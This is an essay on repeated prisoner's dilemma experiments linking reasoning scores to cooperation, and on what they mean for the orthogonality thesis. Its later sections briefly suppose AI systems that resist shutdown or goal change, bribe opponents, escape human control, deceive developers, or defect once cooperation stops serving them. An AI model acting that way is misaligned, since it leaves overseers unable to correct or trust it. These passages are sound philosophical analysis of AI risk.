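# Intelligence and Cooperation in Dilemma Games: What the Evidence Implies for the Orthogonality Thesis

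## Dilemma games and when cooperation pays

The orthogonality thesis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis comes up mostly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, but some readers see evidence against it in experimental economics. When people play certain games repeatedly, groups with higher scores on a reasoning test cooperate more. If more intelligent people treat one another better, perhaps intelligence brings better goals with it. Whether that follows depends on why the high scorers cooperate, which is hard to judge without knowing how the games work.

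A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it serves another goal. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone wants to complete for their own sake. People file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with things they do want. Someone who gets better at filing on time has become more competent, but nobody would infer that their final goals have changed. Cooperation can also be instrumental. One player may cooperate because they care how their partner fares and another because cooperating earns them more money, yet their behavior may look identical.

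### The prisoner's dilemma played once

The standard game for studying this is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first known experiment with it in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal that makes confessing the better choice whatever the other does. Yet both suspects are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

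Experimenters replace the prison terms with points that they later exchange for cash. The main experiment on intelligence and cooperation is that of Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Their participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick, earned 0.004 pounds a point. Both players chose at the same time, for these payoffs:

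| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 48, partner 48 | You 12, partner 50 |
| **You defect** | You 50, partner 12 | You 25, partner 25 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is the 50 points for defecting on a cooperator. R, the reward, is the 48 for mutual cooperation, and P, the punishment, is the 25 for mutual defection. S, the "sucker's payoff", is the 12 for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most experimenters also want 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here 2R is 96 and T + S is 62, so the pair does best by cooperating every round.

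In a one-shot game, two people play only once. Suppose a player cares only about their own points. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 50 and cooperating earns 48. If the partner defects, defecting earns 25 and cooperating earns 12. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. If the partner reasons the same way, both defect and get 25 each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

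The argument for defecting is short and hard to fault, but it assumes that players care only about their own points. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points, and the partner gets 48 points instead of 12. Anyone with a modest concern for the partner might choose to do that. So if a player understands the rules, cooperating in a one-shot game is some evidence of what they want.

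### Repetition

Repeating the game can give selfish players a reason to cooperate, because each can respond in later rounds to what the other did earlier. How much repetition helps depends on how the game ends. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Two selfish players will defect in round ten, because no round follows it. They will also defect in round nine, because they know that both will defect in round ten whatever they do, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Real people often ignore it and cooperate until the last few rounds, but in theory, selfish players who are certain of each other's rationality have no reason to cooperate when they know which round is the last.

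Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. After each round, a computer draw determines whether the same pair plays again. The chance of another round is called the continuation probability, written δ (delta). Players know this probability, which stays the same throughout, but they can't tell in advance which round will be the last. A game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, or four when δ = 0.75 and two when δ = 0.5, the two values that Proto and colleagues used. When a game ends, each player starts another with a new, anonymous partner.

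Some writers call δ the "shadow of the future". The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that people have used it to explain why manners are better in a village, where people will meet again, than in a metropolis.

The simplest way to work out how much future rounds must matter before a selfish player cooperates is to assume a partner who starts by cooperating, continues as long as the other player does, and answers any defection by defecting forever. This is the grim strategy, and its punishment is the harshest available in the game. John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment.

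Against a grim partner, a player who always cooperates earns 48 in every round, for an expected total of 48/(1−δ). A player who defects at once earns 50 in the first round. After that the partner defects for good, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 25 a round. It is enough to look at defection in the first round, because with a constant δ the future looks the same from every round: if defecting does not pay now, it will not pay later either. The selfish player therefore cooperates when

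48/(1−δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives

48 ≥ 50(1−δ) + 25δ = 50 − 25δ

and so δ ≥ 2/25 = 0.08. In letters, δ must be at least (T−R)/(T−P). The number is small because the temptation is small. Defecting gains 2 points once and then costs 23 points, the difference between 48 and 25, in every later round that takes place. Even a one-in-twelve chance of another round is enough to make that a bad trade.

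Other payoffs give very different thresholds. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports experiments with 266 undergraduates at New York University on several games, including the Warwick game. The games all used the payoffs of 50, 25 and 12 but varied the reward for mutual cooperation. The threshold rises to 0.4 with a reward of 40 and to 0.72 with a reward of 32. By this measure, Proto and colleagues chose a game very favorable to cooperation, and both of their values of δ are far above its threshold of 0.08.

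### What a selfish player has to believe

The threshold is limited because it treats the partner's strategy as known. Always defecting is also stable, because the best reply to a partner who defects in every round is to do the same, however large δ is. A selfish player who meets a stranger does not know which kind of partner they have. If they open with cooperation and the stranger defects, they lose 13 points, scoring 12 instead of the 25 they would have scored by defecting.

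To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone either plays grim or always defects. These are the expected totals for one repeated game:

| Your strategy | δ = 0.75, partner grim | δ = 0.75, partner always defects | δ = 0.5, partner grim | δ = 0.5, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 192 | 87 | 96 | 37 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

The entries for δ = 0.75 assume that a match lasts four rounds on average. Two grim players each earn 48 per round, for an average total of 192. When a grim player meets a defector, the grim player earns 12 in the first round and the defector earns 50. Both then earn 25 per round for an average of three more rounds, which brings their totals to 87 and 125. Two defectors each earn 25 per round, for an average total of 100.

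Let p be the share of partners whom the player expects to play grim, with the rest always defecting. At δ = 0.75, playing grim earns an expected 192p + 87(1−p) points, and always defecting earns 125p + 100(1−p). Playing grim therefore earns 67 points more than defecting against a grim partner and 13 points less against a defector. It is at least as good as defecting when 67p ≥ 13(1−p), or p ≥ 0.1625, so the player needs to expect only about 16% of partners to play grim.

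At δ = 0.5 the possible loss is still 13 points, since it all falls in the first round. The possible gain shrinks to 96 − 75 = 21, because future rounds of mutual cooperation count for less. The condition becomes 21p ≥ 13(1−p), so the player has to expect at least about 38.2% of partners to play grim. A purely selfish person who puts the share at a quarter would cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, with the same goal and the same beliefs about other people.

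These figures would be the same for tit for tat, a more forgiving strategy than grim, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It earns the same totals in each of these pairings. The reward for cooperation matters much more. If mutual cooperation paid 32 instead of 48, a selfish player at δ = 0.75 would gain only 3 points by playing grim with a grim partner, and would have to expect 13 in 16 partners (81%) to play grim for this to be worthwhile. Selfish players could still cooperate, but few people would be confident enough to try it.

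Real players seem to respond to this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 earlier papers. They looked at the first round of each person's seventh repeated game, when people already had some experience. About 14% cooperated where δ was too low for selfish players to sustain cooperation, and about 49% did where it was high enough. Cooperation varied widely among the games with a high enough δ, and in some of them nearly everyone defected. Part of this variation is accounted for by the share of cooperative partners a selfish player would need to expect for cooperation to be worthwhile. Among games where that share was below half, cooperation was more common the lower the share was.

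Experiments that ask people what they expect provide more direct evidence. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) analysed 394 students at Purdue University who played with δ = 0.75 and the payoffs of Dal Bó and Fréchette. Each student picked one of ten complete strategies and estimated how common each of the ten was among the others. In the first game, about half chose a strategy whose expected earnings, given those beliefs, were at least 95% of the maximum, and about a quarter chose the best one. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) also found that beliefs differ widely between people and that people's strategies make sense given their beliefs. This pattern is what one would see if most players were trying to earn points and disagreed about what their partners would do. It does not prove that they were selfish, because kind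 people may expect kindness from others, which would also link hopeful beliefs to cooperation.

The calculations above assume no concern for other players. A wholly selfish person can keep cooperating in a repeated game, and at δ = 0.75 needs to be only mildly optimistic about the other players to start. For such a person, cooperation is an instrumental goal, and it lasts only as long as the partner is prepared to retaliate. With a partner who always cooperates, they will defect every round, because defecting earns an expected 200 points instead of 192.

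In *Why societies cooperate*, a column for general readers, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) called this motive "insightful self-interest" and listed it beside warm feelings and good norms as a possible source of cooperation. In a long repeated game, any of the three could produce the same unbroken run of cooperative choices. An anonymous one-shot game separates self-interest from the other two, because a selfish player with no future rounds to consider defects. A more able selfish player would, if anything, see the reason to defect more easily.

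## The finding that higher-scoring groups cooperate more

Economists had signs of this pattern before anyone sorted players by ability. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Garett Jones (2008) examined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at different universities between 1959 and 2003. Jones compared the cooperation rates with each university's average score at the time on the SAT, an American admissions test. According to Proto and colleagues' summary, cooperation was 5% to 8% higher for every 100 SAT points.

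The pattern appears across four decades of experiments, so it probably does not come from one team's choice of payoffs or instructions. But universities differ in more than test scores. Students at a selective university may be wealthier or trust their fellow students more, and a comparison of averages cannot easily separate these factors from ability. Because the SAT average describes the university rather than the participants, it also doesn't show whether the high scorers in a given experiment cooperated more than the low scorers, and it gives little idea of why they would.

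### Testing the players themselves

Researchers who tested the players directly got mixed results. *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) reviews several of them. In 1974, Terhune had pairs play 150 rounds and found a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair's average test score and how often both cooperated, too weak to distinguish from chance. Segal and Hershberger found a correlation of 0.31 in 1999, but their players were twins who knew they were playing each other for 100 rounds, and twins have unusual reasons to cooperate whatever their scores. In 2009, Hirsh and Peterson found no significant relation between a player's own score and how often that player cooperated over ten rounds.

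Al-Ubaydli and colleagues ran their own ten-round game with students at George Mason University and analyzed the choices of 167 of them. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each player $1 and mutual defection paid each 25 cents. If only one player defected, the defector got $1.50 and the cooperator got nothing. After the game, the students took a version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of each pattern.

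A player's own Raven score did not significantly predict how often that player cooperated, but the pair's average score did predict how often both cooperated in the same round. Mutual cooperation occurred in 22% of rounds on average, and was about 10 percentage points more common when both partners scored one standard deviation higher. Both results can hold because mutual cooperation depends on timing. Two players who each cooperate in half the rounds may cooperate together in anywhere from none to half of them, depending on how often they choose the same rounds. There may also be a small individual effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

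Raven scores made no difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second, among the 51 players who had started with mutual cooperation, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again, by 11 to 28 percentage points depending on the statistical model. With so few players, these estimates are only suggestive. The students knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, so backward induction implies defection in every round, but 52% cooperated in the first round and 23% in the last.

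### How the Warwick experiment worked

The Warwick experiment, which Proto and colleagues published in its final form in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019, is much larger. The researchers put high scorers in one room and low scorers in another and had each group play among themselves, instead of looking for correlations among people who happened to meet. Of the 792 participants, 240 played the prisoner's dilemma in groups formed by Raven score, 110 played it in mixed groups, and 236 played it in groups formed by personality. The other 206 played different games in groups formed by Raven score.

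On the first day, participants had 30 seconds for each of 30 Raven items. The researchers picked three items at random and paid a pound for each one answered correctly. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest played in another. Each new partner was chosen at random from the same session. Most sessions lasted about 45 minutes, long enough for dozens of games.

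The researchers did not tell participants how they had been divided. Of the roughly 100 participants later asked to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence. People who knew they were in a room of high scorers might have expected more cooperation from others, which would give even a selfish player more reason to cooperate. Proto and colleagues also ran two sessions in which they told participants their own scores and the session average. Cooperation was similar to that in the other sessions, though two sessions are too few to settle whether this knowledge affects cooperation.

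At δ = 0.75, the four high-scoring sessions had 66 participants, who averaged 20.1 out of 30, and the four low-scoring sessions had 64, who averaged 14.4. The groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, personality, attitude to risk or cultural background. "Low-scoring" is relative, since the participants were university students. Participants across the whole study averaged 16.9, compared with 18.4 for a British reference sample rescaled to the shorter test, but they had a much tighter time limit. Allowing for this, the researchers judge that they did at least as well as the reference sample.

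The design removes the differences between universities that complicate Jones's comparison. But the researchers could only sort people by ability, not assign ability at random, so the groups may also have differed in some unmeasured trait associated with high Raven scores, such as familiarity with abstract puzzles.

### What happened at δ = 0.75

Over the first 20 rounds or so, the cooperation rates of the high-scoring and low-scoring groups were statistically indistinguishable. The rates then gradually diverged, until the high-scoring groups were cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds while the low-scoring groups stayed at around 40%. Over whole sessions, the rates were 69% and 43%. The high scorers earned an average of 38.5 points a round and the low scorers 33.2. Constant mutual defection would have yielded 25 points a round, and constant mutual cooperation 48.

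The same divergence appeared in all four pairs of sessions, although it was weaker in one, where a very slow participant kept the high-scoring group from playing many games. This agreement is more reassuring than the number of participants because players in the same room influence one another. If a few people start defecting, their partners learn to expect defection and defect against later partners. So 130 people in eight rooms provide less independent evidence than 130 people who never met.

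High scorers also decided faster, playing an average of 116 rounds to the low scorers' 80, so their greater cooperation might have come from more practice. Proto and colleagues checked this by comparing the groups after similar amounts of play. They estimated from people's choices that 21% of the high scorers were by then following a strategy of always defecting, compared with 43% of the low scorers. Extra practice may have widened the gap, but it does not explain all of it.

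A player's own score mattered as well as the group's. The researchers pooled 526 people who had played the prisoner's dilemma in the various treatments and compared players within the same session. The highest score was associated with a cooperation rate more than 30 percentage points above that of the lowest. In the George Mason result, by contrast, a player's own score predicted little. One likely reason is that the George Mason students played only ten rounds in all. At Warwick, the groups' cooperation rates had not yet diverged after twenty.

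### Mixed sessions

In eight further sessions at δ = 0.75, Proto and colleagues did not separate participants by score. The 110 participants cooperated in 65% of rounds, close to the 69% in the high-scoring sessions. Cooperation rose over time in both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of each session. The higher-scoring half cooperated more throughout and earned more per game, although earnings had converged by the end.

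Most of the gap between the separated groups comes from the low-scoring rooms. Over the first 12 repeated games, after adjustment for session size and game length, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in those rooms than in the mixed rooms, which reduced each player's earnings by about 3.5 points a round. The high-scoring and mixed rooms did not differ significantly. On these figures, low scorers cooperated much more when mixed with high scorers, and high scorers lost little from the mixing. This comparison is less clean than the one between the separated groups, because the researchers ran the mixed sessions in 2016 and the separated ones in 2013, and the participants may have differed in other ways.

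### A lower chance of another round

If high scorers are simply more cooperative people, they should cooperate whatever the chance of another round. Proto and colleagues tested this with another 110 people, using the same payoffs but a 50% chance of another round (δ = 0.5). In all four low-scoring sessions, cooperation fell from about half of choices to very little. Of the four high-scoring sessions, cooperation fell in two, stayed roughly level or rose slightly in a third, and climbed almost to 100% in the last, session 7.

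The researchers treat session 7 as an anomaly and conclude that, without it, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates. There is some reason to discount it, since it had only ten players, and a few persistent cooperators can quickly change what everyone expects in a group that small. But it was one of only four high-scoring sessions, and the researchers set it aside after seeing the result. With every session included, the cooperation rates are 39% for the high scorers and 28% for the low scorers. The safest conclusion is that the gap shrank from 26 points at δ = 0.75 to 11 or fewer.

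This is good evidence that high scorers don't cooperate unconditionally. It is weaker evidence about whether they care for their partners, because δ = 0.5 is still well above 0.08, the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium for selfish players. The players in session 7 may have been generous, or they may have noticed that most people in the room were cooperating and that they would earn more by doing the same.

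The earnings support this point. For the last five games at δ = 0.5, Proto and colleagues estimated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies in each group. Among the high scorers, including session 7, cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors would earn 30.2 points a round, almost the same as the 30.0 from always defecting. Among the low scorers, always defecting would earn more, at 27.9 points to 25.2. So high scorers who kept cooperating were not giving up money by doing so. Testing what they do when cooperation cannot pay would require a one-shot game, or a repeated game with δ below the threshold.

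### Three other games

Proto and colleagues also had groups of high and low scorers play three games with different incentives, all at δ = 0.75.

In the Stag Hunt, each player chooses stag or hare. A player who chooses hare always earns 25 points. A player who chooses stag earns 48 if the other player also chooses stag, and nothing otherwise. Cooperating here means both choosing stag. Once they do, neither is tempted to stop, because a player who switched to hare would immediately get 25 points instead of 48.

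In the Battle of the Sexes, the players earn nothing unless they coordinate. They can coordinate in two ways. One gives the first player 48 points and the second 25, and the other reverses these amounts. A pair can share the higher payoff by alternating between the two. Again, a player who breaks the pattern loses points immediately.

The researchers devised the last game, the Battle of the Sexes with Compromise, for this study. Two players who both compromise get 48 points each. If one holds out for their preferred outcome while the other compromises, the first gets 52 and the second 12. If both hold out, they get 10 each. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that a player can gain 4 points now by abandoning a compromise that would benefit both players in later rounds. It differs in that the best reply to a partner who holds out is to compromise.

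The average earnings show where the groups differed:

| Game | High-scoring groups, points per round | Low-scoring groups, points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.5 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
| Battle of the Sexes with Compromise | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| Stag Hunt | 45.2 | 44.5 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 23.9 | 23.1 |

In the game with a compromise, the two groups started alike, as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. Compromise then became more common among the high scorers and less common among the low scorers. In the stag hunt, both groups soon settled on stag and stayed with it. Their earnings were close to the maximum of 48, which left little room for a difference. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also had their students play a repeated stag hunt, and Raven scores did not predict whether individuals or pairs chose stag.

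The two groups coordinated equally often in the Battle of the Sexes, and their earnings did not differ significantly. High scorers alternated more between the two coordinated outcomes, by over 10 percentage points even late in the session, while low scorers more often repeated the same one. Both outcomes pay the pair a total of 73 points, so alternating divides the points more evenly without adding to them.

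Proto and colleagues conclude that ability makes a large difference when players must give up an immediate gain to protect a later one, and little difference otherwise. They formed this hypothesis while studying the prisoner's dilemma sessions and then chose the other games to test it, which makes the later results stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterward. One flaw in the test is that the low scorers in the game with a compromise were significantly more conscientious than the high scorers, so the researchers had to correct for this difference statistically.

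### First moves and stated motives

Players make their first move in a session before seeing anyone else play, so that move is a natural place to look for greater goodwill toward strangers among high scorers. At δ = 0.75, the two groups did not differ significantly in the first round. When Proto and colleagues combined all their prisoner's dilemma data, higher scorers appeared somewhat more likely to cooperate on the first move, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect (p = 0.16).

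Agreeableness, a personality trait that covers altruism and trust, predicted cooperation in the first round. When the researchers grouped participants by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 points more at the start, but the difference became small as play went on. By contrast, groups with higher and lower Raven scores differed little at first and a lot later.

A difference that grows during play could come from what people learn about the game and one another, or from a change in how they feel about the other players. Choices alone do not easily separate the two, so Proto and colleagues asked some participants about their motives after play. The questionnaire asked whether they agreed that they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do, and whether they had done so because "It makes me feel nice". High and low scorers did not differ significantly on either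 question (p = 0.74 and p = 0.24).

These answers are the study's most direct evidence about motives, but they are limited. The researchers asked only people in the later sessions, 66 at δ = 0.75 and 66 at δ = 0.5. With a sample of this size, a high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a modest one. People are not always good at reporting why they did something, and a person can value a partner's payoff without feeling virtuous about it. Even so, the high scorers at δ = 0.75 answered soon after a long period of mostly successful cooperation, when any new warmth toward their partners should have been fresh.

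## The view that the finding cannot touch a claim about possibility

Even if the high scorers at Warwick had cooperated because they cared more about their partners, a defender of the orthogonality thesis could still hold it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and the experiment tested only a few hundred actual people. On this view, no result from a prisoner's dilemma could count against the thesis, whatever the players' motives.

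### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, almost every point would represent an agent that could exist. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that this is a claim about logical possibility. It does not imply that people could easily give a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, a goal of their choosing.

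Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. Armstrong's narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Wanting only one's own points is a simple goal that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence, so the narrower thesis still covers it.

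Bostrom's defense of the orthogonality thesis depends heavily on a narrow sense of "intelligence", roughly skill at planning. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, Bostrom argues that an agent might plan brilliantly and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

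This definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also limits which evidence bears on it. A finding that wise people are kind would not be relevant unless wisdom came with skill at planning. A Raven score is also not quite what Bostrom means by intelligence, since it is at best a proxy for skill at achieving goals.

### Why a correlation among people does not refute it

Refuting a claim that something can exist requires showing that it cannot. A correlation shows only that some combinations are more common than others. If reasoning ability and concern for others both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, which is high for two psychological traits, people two standard deviations above average in ability would be, on average, one standard deviation above average in concern for others. Yet about 12% of them would care less about others than the average person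 does. Even a correlation this strong would not show that a brilliant and callous person is impossible.

Among eminent scientists, Armstrong counts Darwin as humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and adds some much worse cases, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons program. Armstrong takes the list as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect ethics. The list shows that great ability and cruelty can occur together, but it can't show how strongly intelligence affects ethics, because one could hand-pick the same names even if brilliant people were usually kinder than everyone else.

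People are also a narrow sample of the minds that could exist. Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the British comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom thinks that intelligent aliens from a social species might well resent free riders or care about their reputation, because evolution would have shaped them too. An artificial mind need not care about these things. The Warwick correlation might depend on something that people share and other minds lack. For example, quick learners may absorb more of the norms of fairness that adults teach them as children. If so, the correlation would reveal little about a mind that never had a childhood.

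In the wiki entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so a claim that none of them has some property has that many chances to be false. He admits that this argument is very generic, since it works for any property. Some properties are impossible no matter how many minds are possible, so counting minds can only shift the burden of proof.

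Armstrong offers a better reason by working out what someone who denies the thesis must believe, which is that there is some goal no efficient agent could have. A society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build an efficient agent with that goal would have to fail, and so would every method of training and every course of evolution. People who badly wanted to achieve the goal themselves, perhaps because of a threat, would also have to fail. It is very hard to believe this about the goal of earning as many points as possible in a prisoner's dilemma.

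### Four claims under one name

The word "orthogonal" causes some of the confusion. Statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated", so it is easy to read Bostrom as claiming that an agent's intelligence reveals nothing about its goals. One version of the thesis in Armstrong's paper, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, can mislead in the same way. It could mean that few combinations of intelligence and final goals are impossible, or that intelligent agents are about as likely to have one goal as another. Armstrong's arguments support only the first reading.

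At least four claims go by the name of orthogonality, and experiments with dilemma games bear on them differently:

| Claim | What a dilemma-game result could show |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent agent with almost any final goal is possible. | No correlation could refute it. One able and wholly selfish player would confirm it for selfishness. |
| Such an agent can exist without any special difficulty beyond that of its goal. | It would count against the claim if able players with some goals were worse at achieving them for no reason in the game itself. |
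| Ability and goals are uncorrelated in some population. | It could refute the claim for the population tested, if the game separated goals from strategy. |
| Capable AI systems will not have good goals by default. | Results from people are weak evidence. Results from AI systems count for more if those systems resemble the ones in question. |

The claim about difficulty comes from Yudkowsky, who calls it the strong form of the thesis. If aliens offered to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. Yudkowsky infers that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well, without being twisted, inefficient or confused about itself. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to be a little stupid, for example because it had to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless.

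The points in the Warwick experiment, like the paperclips in this story, had no value in themselves. Participants presumably wanted them only because the researchers exchanged them for cash, and the high scorers on the intelligence test were better at getting them. The calculation that favors cooperation doesn't depend on why a player wants points, so an agent that wanted them for their own sake could make the same calculation. If anything, this fits the strong form of the thesis. But it is a limited illustration, because Yudkowsky's claim also covers agents that examine and rewrite their own goals, which no participant had to do.

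The Warwick results could in principle count against the claim that ability and goals are uncorrelated among people, but Bostrom does not make that claim. Even then, they would count against it only if the high scorers differed in their goals and not merely in their strategy. Their lower cooperation at δ = 0.5 and their similar answers about motives give little reason to think their goals differed.

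### Whether possibility is enough to worry about

Critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that if it claims only that a brilliant agent with terrible goals could exist, it provides no basis for predicting that anyone will create one. Similarly, people could build a bridge that collapses under a bicycle, but nobody avoids bridges for that reason, because what matters is how often people build bad ones. Predicting whether someone will create such an agent requires some idea of which goals tend to accompany high ability in the systems people actually build, and evidence about correlations is relevant to that.

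A commenter on the online post *Orthogonality is expensive* writes that the argument for AI danger would fail if AI performance correlated strongly enough with values that suit humans. The commenter suggests that this correlation could arise if AI improved slowly and did not deceive people, because developers could then delete systems that misbehaved and keep those that behaved well.

Some writers reject what they call the practical version of the thesis. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepted that version could no longer see education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. This worry is a reason to doubt that ability and goals are unrelated, but it does not count against the claim about possibility, because education could improve most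 people without making an educated tyrant impossible.

Defenders of the thesis can answer that they never meant it to yield a forecast on its own. Yudkowsky wants it to support two modest conclusions: that people could build a nice AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice anyway. Armstrong thinks it matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This is a fair reply, but it concedes most of what the critics want. The thesis makes no prediction about how often ability and good goals occur together, so the Warwick data cannot refute it, but nobody can use it to judge how worried to be either.

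Bostrom even describes how intelligent agents might develop more cooperative final goals. An agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it to keep a bargain, so it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. If more capable agents were better at this, ability and trustworthiness would go together, and the thesis would still be true. But the method works only if others can inspect an agent's goals. The Warwick players were anonymous and could see only each other's moves, so a player had little to gain by becoming trustworthy instead of just acting that way.

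### Extrapolating from people

*Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, an online forum for discussions of rationality and AI, introduced readers to Jones's comparison of universities. Its author's first reaction was that the study has no implications for AI or intelligent aliens, because they do not have human motivations. The author also asked whether intelligence goes with effective retaliation, with probing for "suckers", and with cooperation in games played once. These questions matter because a player who cooperates with those who retaliate and exploits those who don't is probably not acting out of kindness.

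The post's reason for dismissing the study concerns what AI systems will be like and has little to do with what is possible. The reason also looks weaker for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Monday AI Radar 22* describes a view called "alignment by default", which holds that early training on human text gives a model a deep understanding of human values and inclines it to act on them, so later training only has to steer it among values it already leans toward. The newsletter adds that alignment is still far from solved. If the view is right, AI systems do have something like human motivations, and findings about people become somewhat more relevant to them. But a model could pick up human values from text without those values improving as it became more capable, and only tests on models could settle whether they improve.

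In a later exchange on the forum, one commenter pointed out that people with higher IQs tend to commit less crime and violence, and complained that people who discuss AI had not engaged with this research. Another replied that larger rockets also tend to be safer. Big rockets like the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones built by start-ups, but nobody should conclude from this that a hastily built rocket a hundred times bigger would be safe.

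The first commenter replied that big rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so builders test them more thoroughly. Nobody tests the brains of more intelligent people more carefully, so nothing similar explains why they would be safer. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in AI, the commenter argued, there should be some explanation of why they seem to be related in people.

It is reasonable to ask why intelligent people commit fewer crimes, but without an answer, nobody can say whether the cause would also operate in a machine, which makes the trend harder to extend to AI. Cooperation in the Warwick game is a better case because it has a plausible cause. A player who defects loses more than they gain when the partner retaliates, and more able players may be quicker to notice this. That cause could apply to machines far more capable than any student, but not where there are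 no later rounds or the partner cannot retaliate. Armstrong likewise says in a footnote that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purpose.

### Whether general intelligence includes reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different problem. They reconstruct the usual argument for danger from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think that each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use different senses of "intelligence", so the conclusion does not follow.

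An AI that escaped human control would need more of the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to ask what a task is for. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal without questioning it. Müller and Cannon doubt that any single kind of intelligence could make AI an existential threat while excluding reflection on goals.

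Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a much-improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would have to realize that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary to them.

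They are probably right that such a system could have the thought, but it could do so without acting on it. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he judges the pill by his present wish that nobody be murdered. A Go program that judged a change of goals by its effect on winning at Go would likewise have reason to refuse, however carefully it reflected. Müller and Cannon answer this kind of argument by pointing out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. That shows that some intelligent minds change in this way, but not that all of them must. People also have many conflicting goals and can revise one in light of another, which an agent with a single goal might not be able to do.

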